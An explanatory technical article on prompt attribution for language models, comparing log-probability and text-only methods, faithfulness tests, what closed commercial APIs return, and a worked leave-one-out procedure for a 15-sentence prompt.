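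This is why Rezaee and colleagues compared ESCI with log-probability methods only by entailment. The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of two text-only methods. ESCI did much worse than string matching on log-likelihood, which rewards exact wording, but better on entailment.

An entailment test would also be biased, because it would favor attributions that use the MExGen scalarizer that measures entailment.

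*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that a test should measure the same number as the attribution and rescore the original answer, since generating a new one addresses a different question. This is good advice for checking an approximation, such as a gradient method that is supposed to estimate changes in log-probability. But such a test can't show whether log-probability or meaning is the better thing to explain, which is the issue when a text-only method is compared with the reference.

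DeltaTrace reports a matched test and a more independent one. The matched test deletes the highest-ranked tokens in 20 steps and rescores the same response after each step. The more independent test hides sentences containing keys and values in a long text, prompts the model for some of the values, and measures how much of the planted text ranks in the top 10% of tokens. The table compares DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier method, on Qwen3.5-9B. Lower is better in the deletion test.

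| Keys requested | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace | Planted text found, FlashTrace | Planted text found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 53% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.158 | 39% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.370 | 0.403 | 11% | 15% |

DeltaTrace found more of the planted text than FlashTrace on all three tasks but did slightly worse in the deletion test. Part of the reversal may be because Liang and colleagues ran FlashTrace with different settings in the two tests. Planted text is a useful check because a model can hardly guess the values without reading it, but with most real prompts we can't be as certain where the answer came from.

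### What removing words does to the input

Deleting words can distort both the reference and its proxies, because a prompt with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The answer's probability can then fall because the text is odd, even if the missing word didn't matter. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, but removing single words often doesn't.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid the gap by averaging over everything that could have filled it. The lower half of their ratio is

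P(r | p with token i unknown) = Σᵥ P(r | p with v in place of token i) · P(v | the other tokens)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Bayes' rule turns the model's next-token probabilities into the second factor. The original token is one of the possible replacements, which puts a ceiling on the score: Aᵢ can't exceed −log P(original token | the other tokens). If the rest of the prompt makes a word 50% likely, its score is at most 0.69, however much the answer depends on it. Deletion has no such ceiling, so two attributions that both use exact log-probabilities can rank the same words differently.

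Another approach is to damage the input less abruptly. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build on an earlier test that hides tokens at random:

1. Scale a method's scores to lie between 0 and 1, then raise them all to the same power so that their average equals a chosen value π.
2. Keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise replace it with zeros.
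3. Measure how far the model's next-token distribution moves from the original one, p, to the new one, q.
4. Average over 15 random draws, and repeat for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

This version measures whether the high-scoring tokens are sufficient to preserve the output. A companion version removes tokens with a probability equal to their scores and measures how much of the output they account for. The distance in step 3 is the Hellinger distance:

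H = (1/√2) · √( Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √qᵥ)² )

A distance between output distributions covers the whole vocabulary, so it gives the original answer no special status. In the three-sentence example, removing B moves the distribution 16% as far as removing A does, while B's log-probability score is 5% of A's.

Huang and Chan added step 1, which corrects a serious flaw in the earlier test. In that test, a method with higher average scores kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 tokens and most gradient methods kept about 20. As a result, random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132) than every established method in the comparison (at most 0.089). Once all methods kept the same expected share of tokens, random scores came last on average for both Llama and Mistral.

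Even on the corrected test, most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, so they were poor at finding a small set of decisive tokens. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average in the removal version, but they chose how many of the model's layers it uses based on its results on this same test. For one of the two models, its lead also depends entirely on the BoolQ dataset. Plain attention and Value Zeroing, a method that blanks out one token at a time, both score higher when averaged over the other four datasets.

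Huang and Chan also ran a conventional deletion test, counting how often the predicted label changed instead of measuring its probability. They reasoned that Value Zeroing should, in theory, be unbeatable on probability, since that is what it measures. Counting label changes weakens this advantage, but Value Zeroing still had the best average on Llama and the second best on Mistral. Attributions built from changes in the output can therefore do well even when the test uses only the label, which a text-only user can see.

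### Noise instead of deletion

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens by adding random noise to their embeddings. For each token, it first finds the largest amount of noise that leaves the predicted next token unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and scores each token by how much the probability of the original prediction falls. Because this noise doesn't change the output text, a text-only version with greedy decoding would give every token a score of zero.

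Across three tasks and six models, Noiser had the highest average faithfulness. But Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the random-hiding test without Huang and Chan's correction, so some of Noiser's lead could come from keeping more of the input.

In their second test, they give a separate judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, the top-scoring half of the words in a prompt such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" and check whether it can supply the missing word. This test doesn't use the explained model's probabilities.

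| Method | Answers the judge recovered | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51% | 0.356 |
| Noiser | 45% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.278 |

The answerability score sums the attribution given to the selected words in the successful cases. Dividing it by the share of recovered answers gives about 0.97 for Noiser and 0.70 for occlusion, so Noiser's higher score reflects more concentrated attributions, not more recovered answers.

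Occlusion hides parts of the input and measures the loss of confidence, much as leave-one-out does. Its first place in a test that isn't circular gives the reference modest support. The support is modest because the judge can probably use its own knowledge to answer "basketball" from the name alone, whether or not the name influenced the smaller model. The test measures whether the selected words support the answer, which is corroborative attribution, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues present the test as a substitute for human judgments of plausibility.

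### Why these words, or why this meaning

The log-probability attribution explains why the model produced these exact words. It suits someone who wants to know where a quoted phrase, a name or a wrong number came from. Someone who cares about the meaning needs a different quantity, the total probability of every answer y′ that means the same as the original answer y:

M(x) = log Σ P(y′ | x), summed over all y′ with the same meaning as y

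In the example with two wordings, the drop in M(x) is 0 for the style sentence and 1.10 for the evidence. For yes-or-no questions, S(x) and M(x) are nearly equal, because only a few variants of each label share its meaning. The log-probability attribution is therefore a sound reference for classification, and wording can't explain the disagreement between models on BoolQ. For summaries and long answers, the two quantities can rank sentences very differently. BERTScore and log-probability attributions had a correlation of 0.58, and in some cases where they disagreed, BERTScore may have been closer to what the user wanted to know. The practitioners who preferred the BERTScore version in MExGen's user study may have been judging by meaning, though they saw only the highlighted text.

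Text similarity doesn't measure M(x) either, because it misses every change in probability that leaves the text the same. Estimating M(x) requires sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning, for example with an entailment model. Log-probability access helps less here than it does for exact words, because there are too many possible wordings to score one by one. Someone with only text access can sample and group answers in the same way.

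## What can be claimed about closed commercial models

The claims an outsider can make about a closed model depend on what its provider returns. For the most capable models, that is now usually only text.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

Many current models write hidden text, called reasoning, before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Two of the GPT-6 models don't offer that setting, so developers can't request log-probabilities from them.

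| Model | Log-probabilities for customers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, until January 14, 2027 |
| Claude models | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A short list of top tokens |

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on that date. They are the only OpenAI models in the eleven-model comparison by Chlenski and colleagues, so customers will soon be unable to repeat that part of the study.

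The entries for Claude and Gemini come from Chlenski and colleagues, and Mindful Modeler reports the same for both families. Gemini 4 is newer than the model they tested, so anyone planning to use it should send a trial request first. The interface also matters. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting Gemini's log-probabilities through the OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface didn't support them.

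Where OpenAI does return log-probabilities, it returns them for at most the 20 most likely tokens per position, according to *Create a model response*, the reference for its main interface. They accompany text the model has just written, and OpenAI lists no option for scoring text that the user supplies. Users also cannot cap a reply below 16 tokens, so they cannot request zero new tokens, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did to score answers from Granite. A user can therefore compute log-odds between two short labels, but not the log-probability of an earlier answer after a change to the prompt.

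The documented options don't always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models in spring 2026 with reasoning turned off. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when a request asked for two or more top tokens, which are usually needed to calculate log-odds. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list came back empty whenever the model had to reply in a fixed format, a common setting for classification. Several later GPT-5 versions did return some log-probabilities, so the statement that GPT-5 models return none is too broad.

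OpenAI's guide doesn't explain why it withholds log-probabilities from reasoning models.

### Probabilities from decision models

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google began selling decision models, which choose among answers that the developer defines in advance. For a yes-or-no question, OpenAI's version returns an estimated probability that a condition is true, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A user could remove one sentence at a time from the input and record how this number changes. This looks similar to log-probability attribution but does not require token probabilities.

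The returned probability may be too coarse to show how much a sentence affects the answer. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked whether a photo contained any mammals and got a probability of exactly 0.0. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, reports Willison's later finding that OpenAI's service returns 1.0 or 0.0 for such questions, while Google's Gemini Decision 1 gave graded values such as 0.92 and 0.05. If the service returns 1.0 both with and without a sentence, the user learns no more than from an unchanged "yes". Graded values are more useful because they can show the size of a change. For example, a fall from 0.92 to 0.05 would be a change of 5.4 in log-odds.

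These scores may also be unreliable measures of confidence. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) recommend calibrating them, that is, adjusting them to match how often the condition is actually true. Calibration that preserves the scores' order doesn't change a leave-one-out ranking for a single prompt, but it changes the size of each effect.

An attribution made this way explains only the decision model. OpenAI built its version of that model on GPT-6 Luna, so it is another stand-in for GPT-6 Astra when explaining Astra's answers.

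### Which claims each kind of access supports

| Claim | Access required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing this passage changes the answer | Text only | Repeated answers with and without the passage |
| This passage mattered more than that one | Text only, if the difference exceeds the sampling noise | Repeated answers without each passage |
| This passage made the answer five times as likely | Log-probabilities for a precise figure, text only for a range | Log-odds for short labels, forced scoring for long text, answer counts for a range |
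| The model used the passage in a particular way | White-box | Experiments on the model's activations |

Chlenski and colleagues propose a "principle of least privilege" for tests of stand-ins, under which a test should require no more access to the closed model than is needed to check the claim. Testing a claim about the effect of removing text requires only the model's outputs. They also note that an attribution measures the causal effect of changing the input but doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

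Suppose a model gives a singer's birthplace correctly, but gets it wrong when one sentence is removed from the prompt. The model may have copied the birthplace from that sentence, or it may have learned the birthplace in training and used the sentence only to identify the singer. Removing the sentence has the same effect in both cases, and exact log-probabilities for the answer wouldn't distinguish them either.

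Claims that a passage didn't matter are harder to support. If the answer stays the same in all 20 runs without the passage, removing it could still change the answer up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. And if another passage states the same fact, the model may have used either one.

Attributions from a stand-in model or the closed model's own explanation can suggest which passages to test, but without that test, neither supports any of the four claims about the closed model.

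OpenAI gives some organizations access that ordinary customers don't have, but mostly to specialized models. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes approval programmes for GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology, and for models that investigate security flaws. These entries don't offer log-probabilities or access to activations.

### Why short benchmarks may not predict reasoning models

Most of the agreement figures come from models that answered short questions directly. A reasoning model has more ways to handle a sentence missing from the prompt. It can work out the missing fact from the rest of the prompt, recall it from training, or respond that the information is missing and decline to answer. OpenAI returns the reasoning only in encrypted form or as a summary, so a user often can't tell which of these happened.

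The response includes the number of reasoning tokens. If removing a sentence leaves the answer unchanged but doubles the length of the reasoning across repeated runs, the sentence probably affected how the model reached its answer. But the token count doesn't show what changed in the reasoning, and a longer prompt or a harder question can also change the count.

Turning reasoning off makes log-probabilities available on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but explanations based on them describe how the model answers without reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so the non-reasoning mode may be a better stand-in for the reasoning mode than another company's model. It still needs the same check as any other stand-in, because a sentence that determines the answer when the model responds immediately may be unnecessary when the model can derive the fact by reasoning.

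Sampling from a reasoning model can introduce another error, because the methods for estimating probabilities from repeated answers assume that the service samples from the model's full distribution at temperature 1. Customers can't set the temperature or top-p for GPT-6 Astra. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. One user in the forum thread on GPT-5.2 believes that OpenAI previously fixed it at 0.98 for some GPT-5 models. With such a limit, a one-token answer with a probability of 1% might never appear, however many samples the user drew, so the counts would reflect the service's output rather than the model's own probabilities.

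Long answers raise a different problem, because they contain many statements that may depend on different parts of the prompt. A sentence in the prompt about a patient's age may determine the recommended dose but not affect the diagnosis. A single similarity score for the whole answer mixes that effect with changes in everything else. It is safer to explain one statement at a time and count how often new answers still contain it.

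### A procedure for a 15-sentence prompt

The following procedure works with text-only access. The sample sizes suit a statement that the closed model makes in about 90% of its answers.

1. Choose one statement from the answer, and decide in advance which wordings count as the same statement.
2. Send the unchanged prompt to the closed model 100 times, and count how often the statement appears.
3. On an open model, compute a text-only attribution and a log-probability attribution for 30 similar prompts, and measure how well they agree.
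4. Remove each of the 15 sentences in turn from the closed model's prompt, collect 20 answers per version, and rank the sentences by how much the count falls.
5. Test the top three sentences with 100 new answers each, and remove all three together for another 100. Also remove one low-ranked sentence as a control, and run the unchanged prompt again.
6. Claim only what the answers from step 5 support.

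| Prompt | Versions | Answers per version | Requests to the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, first run | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Each sentence removed | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| Each of the top three removed | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| All of the top three removed | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Low-ranked sentence removed | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Unchanged, second run | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | | 1,000 |

At the prices in OpenAI's changelog, 1,000 requests to GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $6, assuming each uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including hidden reasoning. The same requests to GPT-6 Luna would cost about 30 cents. A decision model could identify which answers contain the statement for a few cents more, though someone would need to check a sample of its judgments by hand.

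Mindful Modeler estimates that Shapley values need at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. With 20 answers for each of 200 altered prompts, using them for the ranking in step 4 would take 4,000 requests instead of 300. Log-probabilities reduce the number of requests for any of these methods. For a yes-or-no answer from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, leave-one-out needs 16 requests, or 80 if the user repeats each one five times to measure the service's own noise.

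### What the open model contributes

Step 3 takes 480 forced-scoring passes and 9,600 generated answers, with 16 versions of each of the 30 prompts and 20 answers per version. It requires no requests to the closed model. The text-only attribution should use the same number of answers and the same matching rule as step 4, because it is meant to show how well the method works where the log-probability result is available for comparison.

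A single prompt wouldn't be enough, because a moderate correlation could easily arise by chance. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of 15 sentences has a standard error of 0.27. Averaging over 30 prompts reduces this to about 0.05.

Besides the correlation, the user should report how often the sentence ranked first by log-probability in the open model is among the top three by text. If this happens for only 20 of the 30 prompts, three candidates are too few for step 5. The result describes the open model, and the loss may be larger or smaller in the closed one. A report should therefore name the open model and not present its agreement figure as the closed model's.

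If the closed model reasons before answering, the open model should too. Forced scoring handles only one line of reasoning at a time, so the user can sample 20 for each version, compute the answer's probability after each one, and average them. Once the reasoning has settled on an answer, that probability is likely close to 0 or 1, so the average may be little more precise than counting how often the model gives that answer.

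### What the results would support

The ranking in step 4 exaggerates the effects of the sentences at the top. If the statement appears 90% of the time and none of the 15 sentences matters, the version with the lowest count would still contain it only 77% of the time on average, just by chance. This is why step 5 uses new answers. Suppose they come out as follows:

| Prompt | Answers containing the statement, out of 100 |
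|---|---|
| Unchanged, first run | 92 |
| Unchanged, second run | 90 |
| Without sentence 4 | 22 |
| Without sentence 9 | 78 |
| Without sentence 12 | 88 |
| Without sentences 4, 9 and 12 | 8 |
| Without sentence 7 (the control) | 91 |

The two unchanged runs differ by two answers, so there is no sign that the service changed between them. The user makes six comparisons: each of the four single removals with the second unchanged run, the removal of sentence 4 with the removal of sentence 9, and the removal of sentence 4 with the removal of all three together. Requiring a difference of about 2.6 standard errors in each comparison keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%.

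Removing sentence 4 lowers the count by 68 points, which is 13 standard errors. The user can also estimate the size of this effect. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in log-probability is 1.0 to 1.8, so removing the sentence makes the statement roughly 2.8 to 6 times less likely.

Removing sentence 9 lowers the count by 12 points, or 2.3 standard errors, which is below the threshold, so its individual effect remains unproven. The user can still claim that sentence 4 mattered more than sentence 9, because their counts differ by 56 points.

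For sentence 12, the count falls by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of 7 points to a fall of 11. The interval rules out a large effect when the other sentences are present, but it doesn't show that the model ignored sentence 12.

Removing sentences 4, 9 and 12 lowers the count by 14 points more than removing sentence 4 alone, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. So sentences 9 and 12 together have some effect when sentence 4 is missing, but the test can't show how much each contributes.

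These results don't support a complete ranking of the 15 sentences, because with 20 answers per version, the order of the lower-ranked ones is mostly noise. They also don't show how the model used sentence 4. For example, deleting it may have left a later "she" without a name to refer to. Another 100 requests, with only the fact in sentence 4 changed, could test this. If the answers change to match the new fact, the model was probably relying on the sentence's content.

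The claim should also state the model version, the reasoning effort and the date. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the name "chat-latest", and a model's behavior can change even under a fixed name. In September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images without changing either name, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.
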